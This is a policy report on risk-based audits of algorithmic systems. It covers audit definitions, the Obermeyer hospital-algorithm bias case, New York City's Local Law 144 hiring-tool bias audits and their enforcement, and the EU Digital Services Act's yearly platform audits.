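# Risk-based audits of algorithmic systems: existing standards and missing pieces

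## What an algorithm audit is and when it is worth having

An algorithm audit assesses a particular algorithmic system, or the organisation responsible for it, against stated expectations, so that someone has to answer for the result. An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks, predicts or decides, together with the people and procedures that use its output. Employers use them to sift job applicants, laboratories to interpret DNA evidence for juries, and governments to help decide who gets benefits. The people affected usually can't tell whether the software works, and often neither can the organisation that bought it.

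The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a joint body of the competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators. Its 2022 discussion paper, *Auditing algorithms*, points out that developers know more about a system than the firms that deploy it, and that those firms know more than their customers or regulators. An auditor with specialist knowledge can close part of this gap.

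Financial auditing also began without uniform standards. English law first required audits in the mid-19th century, to protect shareholders from misconduct by directors, but auditors then had no professional body or set training. In the US, independent audits became routine only in the 1930s, after the 1929 crash led Congress to require audited statements from public companies. The German Marshall Fund's policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, which recounts this history, finds no settled understanding of what an algorithm audit is. In legislation, "audit" can mean anything from a company's own questionnaire to a rigorous review by independent experts.

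### The parts of an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, usefully define an audit as an assessment of a named target against expectations, done by people separate from the team that built the target and meant to hold someone to account. They exclude academic papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract, because nobody in particular has to respond to such papers. In practice, it helps to break an audit into five parts: target, criteria, evidence, conclusion and consequence.

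The DRCF gives the example of a supermarket whose cameras estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. An audit could cover the face-analysis model alone or the whole checkout procedure, including the shop assistant who can overrule the camera. The two audits can have different results, because a mediocre model with an attentive assistant may do less harm than a good model that staff never question.

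The audit criteria are the specific requirements the auditor judges the target against. For the camera, they might be that it lets through at most one in a hundred 16-year-olds, and that its error rates for any two ethnic groups differ by at most two percentage points. (These thresholds are made up.) "The system should be fair" is too vague to be a criterion, because two competent auditors could test it in incompatible ways.

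The DRCF sorts audits into three types by what the auditor examines. In a governance audit, the auditor reads policies and documents and checks whether the organisation followed them. In an empirical audit, the auditor compares inputs with outputs, for example by sending in mystery shoppers or running a set of test photographs. In a technical audit, the auditor examines the code, the training data and the quantity that the developers set the software to optimise. An empirical audit can show that the camera misjudges one group of teenagers but generally not why, so regulators may treat it as a first step before a technical audit.

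An audit concludes with a judgement on each criterion. The assurance level is how much confidence that judgement deserves, given the auditors' access, time and tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models, sets out four levels. The higher levels cost more because the auditors take less on trust and try to rule out deception as well as honest error.

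The last part of an audit is the consequence, meaning what somebody must do about the findings, such as repair the system, withdraw it, compensate people or pay a fine. This part often fails. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also looked at audits by journalists, civil society, regulators, law firms and consultants. Only a subset had led to the changes the auditors wanted.

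Several related activities are also called audits but lack one or more of these parts. A model evaluation measures some property of a model. For example, a developer might report that its camera estimates 94% of ages correctly, but nobody has yet said whether 94% is good enough or what happens if it isn't. *Frontier AI Auditing* also distinguishes verification, which is checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit may use both evaluation and verification.

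An impact assessment is a forecast of whom a system might hurt. An organisation usually writes its own early in a project, to work out what to change before anyone builds the system. An auditor can later check whether the forecast was accurate.

A certificate states that a system or an organisation met some standard on some date. An audit may produce one, but the certificate can quickly become outdated. The DRCF notes that some firms retrain their models weekly or even daily, after which earlier test results may no longer hold, and that a certificate applies only to the use the auditor examined.

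*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" to "audit" for a combined check of process and technology, on the grounds that "audit" sounds punitive and after the fact. This objection has some merit, since a firm may welcome help but fear inspection. But a check meant mainly to help the firm improve puts less pressure on anyone to answer for a bad result.

### First, second and third parties

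In a first-party audit, an organisation audits its own system, preferably through a team that did not build it. In-house auditors can see nearly everything and can step in before launch. The public rarely hears what they found, although in 2018 the press reported that Amazon had dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. A second-party audit, in the older sense from quality management, is a customer's check on a supplier. A third-party audit is done by a body that did not build the system and does not use or buy it.

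Writers disagree about where the second category ends and the third begins, mostly because they disagree about how to classify auditors who are paid by the auditee (the organisation under audit). Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), count any contractor as a second party and keep "third-party" for people with no contract with the auditee, such as journalists and academics. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor under contract "internal", even the "independent auditors" that EU law requires large online platforms to hire. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "third-party" for auditors with deep access to a company's secrets, which would be hard to get without some kind of contract. The same audit by an accounting firm could therefore be called internal, second-party or third-party, depending on the author. It seems better to ask separately whether the auditor builds,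 uses or buys the system, and who chose and paid the auditor.

Companies have a commercial interest in how an audit is labeled. The company pymetrics, which screens job candidates, paid academics to examine its code and then marketed the published study as a third-party audit, although several of its employees co-wrote it. Many researchers from the conference that had published the study objected in an open letter.

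Independence also reduces an auditor's access. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, no first-party (in-house) auditors reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of second-party (contracted) and 50% of third-party auditors did. However, half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their results, while many in-house and contracted auditors often could not. The groups had only 12, 16 and 11 people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the trade-off makes sense because whoever controls the data can set terms for seeing it.

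### Two meanings of "risk-based"

"Risk-based auditing" has two meanings. In the first, a regulator or company decides which systems to audit, and how deeply and often, according to the harm each system could do. They usually do this by sorting systems into risk tiers, each with its own set of duties. The DRCF writes, for example, that a deep technical audit may suit medical screening but be unnecessary in most other contexts. The German Marshall Fund contrasts software that sorts people by biometric features for the police with software that detects whether office space is in use.

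In the second sense, an auditor spends more of the limited hours in a single audit where a serious fault is most likely or would do the most harm. Financial auditors, for example, go through a company's large, unusual transactions but only sample its stationery bills. An auditor of the supermarket camera would test thousands of faces of people aged 16 to 20 and very few of people over 60. In the scheme that Birhane and colleagues use, much of this choosing happens in the first stage of an audit, called harms discovery, when the auditor works out who might suffer and how before picking standards and tests.

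A regime can tier systems by risk without targeting its audits well, or the reverse. A law might sort systems into careful tiers and then prescribe one fixed calculation for everything in a tier, which leaves the auditor no room to follow a suspicion. Or a company might commission a well-targeted audit of a harmless app. Mistakes in tiering leave a dangerous system with a light check or none. An auditor who examines the wrong things still produces an audit that looks thorough.

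### The field in 2022, and what has changed

*Who Audits the Auditors?* gives the best early picture of who was auditing algorithms. It catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in the work or close to it, interviewed ten leading figures, and received 152 replies to an anonymous survey. Only 56 of the respondents had personally taken part in an audit.

Most of these auditors had built their own methods. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. They tended to check what they could measure. Over three-quarters checked accuracy, fairness and the quality of training data, while about half checked whether people had a way to report harm or appeal a decision. Of 43 auditors asked to link to documentation of their process, seven did, and four linked to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients.

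The most troubling findings concern whether audits lead to change. Eighty per cent of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made, and 65% said that auditees would not commit to fixing problems within a set time. Auditors ranked cost and getting organisations to agree to an audit as their biggest barriers. Some interviewees attributed this reluctance to lawyers, who reason that a company is safer not knowing how much its model discriminates.

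Almost all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, 53% only for high-stakes systems and 42% for every system. This split is a disagreement about risk-based auditing in the first sense. Formal accreditation of auditors, in which an authority recognizes an auditor as competent and impartial, ranked near the bottom of the regulatory measures respondents wanted. Most replies came from the US and few from outside North America and Europe, so the survey reflects the views of one professional community at the time it was taken.

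The DRCF reached a sharper conclusion in the same year, after 14 expert interviews and two workshops. It wrote that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". The regulators meant standards for building systems, conducting audits and judging performance. If a consultant tells a bank that its lending model has a weakness, the bank can act on the tip whatever method the consultant used. But if the consultant tells the public that the model has passed, the public needs to know what passing involves and whether another auditor would have reached the same verdict. The regulators published the paper to start a discussion, not as policy, and much of it reports what interested parties told them, but this argument doesn't depend on whom they consulted.

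Both documents are now partly out of date. When they appeared, the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act were still proposals, and New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software had yet to take effect. All three are now law. Work on the quality of auditors has also started. In September 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a plan for the market, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, with three possible models for quality control. The UK government committed to convening a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession, and to a framework of the skills it would need. By then UKAS, the national accreditation body, was developing accreditation for firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. This management system standard covers how an organisation runs its AI processes, so a firm can satisfy it and still sell a product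 that performs badly.

The gap the DRCF identified has narrowed less than this activity suggests. The accountancy body ICAEW, in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), wrote that questions remained about what good-quality AI assurance should look like. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the same roadmap, listed uncertainty over standards among the main obstacles and cited a government projection that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, still count the lack of standardised tools and metrics among the main difficulties, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the standards for outside work with AI developers as nascent. More organisations now have to buy audits, but in many areas what they get is still closer to advice.

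### A fault that outsiders found

The best argument for auditing, even while the practice is this immature, is probably a case in which an outside examination found a large problem. Many US hospitals run care management programmes, which give extra nursing time and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so hospitals rely on commercial software that gives each patient a risk score. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the US each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

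The researchers worked with an academic hospital and studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients with scores above the 55th. The researchers compared each score with how ill the patient was in the year it was supposed to predict, as measured by diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure.

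Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26.3% more chronic conditions on average (4.8 versus 3.8). To see how this affected the allocation of places, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

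The software did not use race as an input. The problem was that its makers had trained it to predict next year's medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The likely reasons include barriers to getting care and differences in how doctors and patients interact. As a result, even an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients.

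This case shows how much an audit's result depends on its criteria. The score predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, using cost prediction as its measure of accuracy. An auditor who had full access to the code but used only that criterion would probably have passed the system.

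Doctors did little to correct the software's results either, although they had the final say on many patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that at equal scores Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two sides then tried a version of the algorithm that predicted a mix of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The repair worked in this test, and the paper describes its rollout as a goal.

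Obermeyer and colleagues had no ties to the manufacturer and no confidentiality agreement. Unlike most outsiders, they had a hospital willing to share the software's inputs, its outputs and what later happened to the patients. With the scores alone, they might have spotted a disparity, but they could hardly have traced it to the choice of cost as the target. This is a single, famous case, so we can't infer from it how often audits find faults this large.

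### False assurance and the arithmetic of stakes

An audit too weak to find serious faults can also do harm by creating false assurance, or unwarranted confidence in the system. The German Marshall Fund calls this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, and gives several examples. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Google submitted an outside assessment that suggested perfect compliance with its privacy programme. Over the same period, several courts ruled against Google, and some of the rulings suggested it had violated federal wiretapping law. The assessors had measured Google against its own goals, so the public could learn very little from the result, even if it was correct. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a nondisclosure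 agreement.

A critical report can also have little effect. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit whose 89-page final report, published in July 2020, harshly criticized the company's decisions. Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them. The audit's conclusion was sound, but nothing obliged the company to adopt any of the proposals.

An example with invented numbers shows how the damage from a weak audit compares with the benefit of a good one. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, the fault would cause $20 million of harm, and an audit costs $100,000. If the auditor finds the fault, the owner repairs it and no harm follows. If the auditor passes a faulty system, people trust it more and check it less, and the harm grows by 10%, to $22 million.

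Without an audit, the expected harm is 10% of $20 million, or $2 million. If an auditor catches half of serious faults, there is a 5% chance that a fault exists and is missed. A missed fault would then cause $22 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1.1 million. The audit reduces expected harm by $900,000 for a fee of $100,000, a net gain of $800,000. If the auditor catches only 5% of faults, the chance of a missed fault is 9.5% and the expected harm is $2.09 million. That is $90,000 more than with no audit, and the fee brings the total loss to $190,000.

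| Harm if the fault strikes | Share of faults caught | Expected harm, no audit | Expected harm, with audit | Net result after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | $2,000,000 | $1,100,000 | gain of $800,000 |
| $20 million | 5% | $2,000,000 | $2,090,000 | loss of $190,000 |
| $200,000 | 50% | $20,000 | $11,000 | loss of $91,000 |
| $200,000 | 5% | $20,000 | $20,900 | loss of $100,900 |

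Let *p* be the chance of a fault, *H* the harm it would cause, *d* the share of faults that the auditor catches, *r* the extra harm from misplaced trust as a share of *H*, and *C* the fee. The net gain from the audit is *pH*[*d* − *r*(1 − *d*)] − *C*. With these figures, an auditor has to catch about 9% of faults before the audit reduces harm, and about 14% before it covers its fee.

The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for a system that could do at most $200,000 of harm. The good audit now loses $91,000. Even an auditor who caught every fault would save only $20,000, so no improvement in skill could justify the $100,000 fee. A lighter check that caught half the faults would pay for itself if it cost less than $9,000. At the full fee, the good audit starts to pay only once the possible harm exceeds about $2.2 million, which is the basic argument for giving more scrutiny to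 systems that could do more harm.

The example may overstate the value of an audit because it assumes that owners repair whatever an auditor finds, which the 2022 survey gives reason to doubt. If owners of the $20 million system ignored half of the faults that the good auditor reported, the net gain would drop from $800,000 to $300,000. The example also ignores false alarms, which cost money to investigate. It leaves out deterrence too, which could make an audit more valuable, since developers who expect an outside review may take more care from the start. The 10% figure for misplaced trust is unreliable and could be far higher for a system that no human double-checks.

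The calculations so far also combine everyone's gains and losses, but the organisation that pays for an audit is often not the one that suffers the harm. In the hospital case, the people harmed were patients who missed out on extra care. With the invented figures, an owner who would bear less than about a ninth of the $20 million loses money by commissioning the good audit, even though it leaves society as a whole $800,000 better off. This gives the owner a financial reason to refuse, apart from any fear of what the auditor might find.

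## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The requirement is narrow. Each year an auditor compares how often the software favours applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer posts the figures on its website. Researchers have since checked what employers posted, interviewed auditors and examined how the city enforces the law, so there is unusually good evidence on how a minimal audit works in practice.

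### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The term covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to turn information about a person into a simple output, such as a score, a category or a recommendation. A program that rates résumés could qualify, but one that only transcribes video interviews does not.

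The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a condition that caused much of the law's later trouble. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined the phrase in a 2023 rule. An employer meets the condition if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, a bank needs an audit if it gives an applicant's software score a weight of 40%, and the interview and work experience 30% each. If it swapped the weights of the score and the interview, it would not need an audit, as long as the score never overruled the other evidence.

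The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit normally uses records of how the tool treated real applicants. Several employers can pool their records in one audit, so the published figures may combine results from many firms rather than show the results at the firm where a person is applying.

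Before using the tool, the employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group. At least ten business days before using it, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to offer one.

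The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later violation. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to notify an applicant.

### The impact ratio

When a tool selects which applicants go forward, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who are selected. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get each group's impact ratio. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software selects 120 men and 63 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.70. The auditor repeats the calculation for ethnic groups and for each combination of sex and ethnicity.

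By convention, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look. The ratio of 0.70 in the example falls short of this "four-fifths rule", and the software would have to select nine more women to meet it. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. One of the worked examples in the city's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, and the rule would not require that employer to change anything.

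The ratio also does not measure how well the tool finds suitable staff. Software that picked people at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group. The required calculation does not cover age or disability.

In a small group, one person can change the ratio a lot. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they justify this and still report the group's size and selection rate. This avoids some meaningless numbers, but the audit then has no ratio for the smallest minorities.

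### A gap the median can miss

Some tools only score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. This method can miss a gap between groups among the top scores because it only counts whether each applicant scored above the median.

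| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 50 | 50 |
| 50–79 | 34 | 46 |
| 80–100 | 16 | 4 |

Half of each group scores above the median, so both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least 80, it will interview 16 men and 4 women, and the ratio for women will be 0.25. An employer with many more applicants than vacancies cares mostly about the top scores, so the published figure could give applicants false assurance.

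Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, looked for this problem in real data. They work for Holistic AI, a bias audit company. A recruitment company gave them the scores that ten models had assigned to 77,460 candidates. The company had used a cut-off of 50 out of 100 to pass or reject candidates. For each model, the team compared the ratios at this cut-off with those at the median, once for sex and once for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three of them, some group had a ratio below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median. The two methods should mostly agree here because the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale. Results at a stricter cut-off could differ more from those at the median.

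Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off. This would catch the gap in the table, though it could also flag gaps at cut-offs that no employer uses. If an employer has a fixed cut-off, calculating the ratio at that cut-off would be simpler.

### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as job-seekers might, about four months after the law took effect. The students looked at 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

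An employer with no posted audit may not use hiring software, may use it in a way that falls outside the law's definition, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance" rather than noncompliance. Of the 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

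The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so we can learn little from it about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent by email, as the rule allows. Missing those emails doesn't affect the count of audits, because employers have to post audits publicly.

The published audits were suspiciously favourable, with only 9 of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told the researchers' colleagues that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, and the researchers could not establish why.

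An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, or $1,500 a day, and the employer pays nothing if the city doesn't notice the violation. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.70 could help federal regulators or rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

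Job-seekers seem unlikely to use the information to decide where to apply, though the law's sponsors hoped they would. When the students failed to find a document, they had often clicked through 17 or more pages. None of the audit reports explained its figures well enough to guide an applicant. Under the 2% exception, the reports left out a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly those of indigenous groups. Even a clear report would not show how the employer's human recruiters treat the same groups, so an applicant who saw a ratio of 0.70 would not know whether a person would be fairer than the software.

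### What auditors ran into

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Getting the data was a major difficulty because the law binds employers, but the vendor often holds the records and may regard them as confidential. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor, and two others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendor and employer had hindered access.

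Some employers had not recorded their applicants' sex or ethnicity, so auditors often guessed from names. According to Groves and colleagues, the city's regulations forbid this. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of the US population is. Wrong guesses tend to hide differences between groups because they mix the groups. In the earlier example, if the auditor misclassified a random fifth of each sex, the ratio would rise from 0.70 to about 0.81 and meet the four-fifths rule.

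The choice of records gives more room for error or abuse. One auditor said the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, and that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor should do. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on fixing problems or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. In some early cases, another department of the employer did the audit on the grounds that it was independent, although the rule excludes the employer's own employees.

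Most of the auditors supported the law's aims but thought it worked badly. They complained about the words "substantially assist", and people familiar with the law's drafting said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. A more forgiving interviewee saw the law as a flawed but necessary first attempt at better laws. Several said it had at least led companies to discuss what their software does. The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, and auditors have a commercial interest in stricter laws. But their accounts of missing and guessed data are specific, and are reason for caution about even the published ratios.

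### A fuller audit

An auditor can examine more than the required calculation. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe the "criterion audit", the method their company, BABL AI, has used for New York audits since 2022. The auditor decides whether the client meets each requirement on a public list, then publishes the verdicts with an overall opinion. For Local Law 144, the list has 14 main criteria.

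Eight of the criteria concern the impact ratio. For example, the client has to describe its data and justify what it counts as a selection, such as an interview or a job offer. It also has to test whether differences in selection rates could be due to chance. With 400 men and 300 women, a gap of nine percentage points or more would arise less than 1% of the time if the software favoured neither sex. The same test would provide very little evidence about a group of 17.

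The other six criteria go beyond the law. Three require a particular person or group in the company to be responsible for the risk of discrimination. That person or group must have defined duties, must have carried them out, and must have some influence over changes to the product. The last three require a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates the ways the tool could be biased.

The risk assessment can change how the auditor judges the statistics. Lam and colleagues give the example of software that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. A ratio based on everyone the software recommended could look fine even if most of the women were on page three. An auditor who knew how recruiters used the list would ask for a measure that took this into account. An auditor who reasoned the same way about the earlier table would find the gap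 that the median doesn't show.

In the New York version, the client does the testing and the auditor checks the evidence, for instance by interviewing staff or watching them repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues argue that this is more efficient and keeps auditors from reviewing their own work, but they accept that direct testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping. A client can also test the wrong thing thoroughly, as the industry did in its evaluations of the hospital software.

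The law also puts demanding auditors at a commercial disadvantage. An employer can comply with an audit that only calculates the ratios, and its tool doesn't have to pass any test, so these auditors compete with firms that ask for less. In financial auditing, looking for the auditor most likely to give a favourable verdict is called opinion shopping. The paper's authors all work for a company that sells more demanding audits, so they have an interest in pointing this out, but the incentive is clear from the law itself.

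### How the city enforced it

The DCWP was poorly prepared for the job. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a city council committee that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this. The agency took an "education-first" approach and had received few complaints.

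In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement and judged it ineffective. The main figures appear in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at 32 companies whose posted audits the DCWP had already checked, finding only one. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, which failed to route 75% of them to the DCWP.

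Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits. The DCWP was therefore checking employers that had disclosed their audits, and it still missed most of the possible faults, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted results.

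The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The scarcity of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted and applicants who receive no notice may never learn that software assessed them. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technology experts. It declined to investigate why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had found. These refusals probably matter more than the promised changes, because an employer that posts nothing is unlikely to attract a complaint.

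It is unclear how much further the agency could go. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement is allowed. The law lets the city's lawyers take violations to court and doesn't require a complaint first. But it gives the agency no express power to demand the internal records that would show whether a company is covered.

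The agency became more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. In October, Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026) reported that the agency had also proposed a rule that would let customers speak to a person instead of a chatbot. The city enacted *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. It is unclear whether any of this has led to penalties under Local Law 144. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement of that law as depending on whether the agency acts on the Comptroller's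 recommendations.

### Is a narrow test worth having?

An inspector can check a fixed, simple test like this one, because the rule lists the figures an employer must post and anyone can divide one rate by another. The Comptroller's findings suggest that a careful reader can spot faults without special access to the software. It would be much harder to prove that a risk assessment was too shallow or that a committee had too little influence. A simple calculation should also cost small employers less than a criterion audit.

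But the test, though simple, can in practice be enforced mainly against employers that accept they are covered. Coverage depends on how much weight recruiters give to a score, which outsiders can't observe and which a company can change or describe differently. If an employer posts nothing and says the law doesn't apply, an inspector has no figures to check.

The definition is also a crude guide to risk. Focusing on tools that dominate a decision makes some sense, since a recruiter who weighs other evidence may correct a tool's mistakes. But a chain can screen 100,000 people without an audit if the tool's score counts for slightly less than the interview, while a firm that fills one vacancy by score alone needs an audit. Every covered tool gets the same basic calculation, whatever the job and however many people apply.

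Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks job-seekers, however the employer claims to use it, and would have employers file reports in a standard format in one public repository. This seems right, partly because the test takes little work. If an audit mostly consists of dividing one rate by another, there is little reason to exempt a company because it gives the score a weight of 30% instead of 40%.

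They also suggest that a law could set a minimum impact ratio. This might well backfire without a wider definition of the software covered, because an employer with a ratio of 0.70 could avoid the minimum by declaring that its recruiters rely mainly on something other than the software.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits, although Washington Legal Foundation describes it as derived from rules such as New York's. Courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their software, but applicants may never see the results.

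## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, largely avoids New York's difficulty in deciding who needs an audit. Regulators can place a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU in a top tier, where it must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit is also far broader than a bias calculation, covering dozens of legal duties, including open-ended ones such as reducing a platform's risks to elections and to children. Two full rounds of reports are public, and platforms were publishing a third in late 2026.

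### Which services the law covers

The threshold for a large platform is a user base of about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the services that reach it and supervises them itself (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). National authorities enforce a shorter list of duties on smaller platforms. The designated services include social networks such as Facebook, TikTok and X, as well as the marketplace AliExpress, the travel site Booking.com and several pornography sites.

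Size is a reasonable first guide to risk, since the same fault hurts more people on a bigger platform, and user numbers are easier to check than how much a recruiter relies on a score. But size doesn't reflect how much harm a service does per user or what people use it for. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by use. Booking.com has to undergo the same kind of audit as TikTok, while a forum with 5 million users that spreads advice on self-harm needs none. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando have also disputed their designation. The EU's General Court rejected their challenges, and both have appealed.

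Designated services must look for "systemic risks" that arise from their design, their algorithms or the way people use them. These include illegal content, damage to human rights, elections or public security, and harm to minors or to users' physical and mental well-being. A service must assess the risks every year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them (Article 34). It must then take measures to reduce them (Article 35). It must also offer users recommendations that don't rely on profiling, publish a repository of its advertisements and share data with researchers. The Commission can fine a service that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

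### What the auditor has to do

Under Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, each service pays for its own audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the details. The service picks the auditor and must check that the firm is competent and independent. For example, a firm that has advised the service on complying with the DSA is a poor choice, but the service may use its ordinary financial auditor.

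Before the audit starts, the service gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, which are the procedures it uses to stay compliant, and the benchmarks it uses to judge its compliance. The auditor can then demand any data, staff interviews, and access to premises and test environments that the work requires. Formally, this is much better access than auditors get in New York.

The auditor next estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about each duty. This is risk-based auditing in the second sense, because the estimate determines how much work the auditor does on each duty. The risk has three components. Inherent risk is the chance that a service of this kind breaches the duty, control risk is the chance that its internal controls fail to catch the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. Financial auditors often multiply the three, but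 the EU rules don't prescribe a formula.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform with many teenage users has a 40% inherent risk of breaching a duty to protect minors, and that its own controls would miss half of such breaches, leaving a 20% chance of an uncorrected breach. To keep the chance of wrongly passing the platform down to 2%, the auditor can miss at most one in ten uncorrected breaches. If a platform with few teenagers had an inherent risk of 8% and equally effective controls, the auditor could miss half of the uncorrected breaches and still reach 2%, so a much lighter check would be enough.

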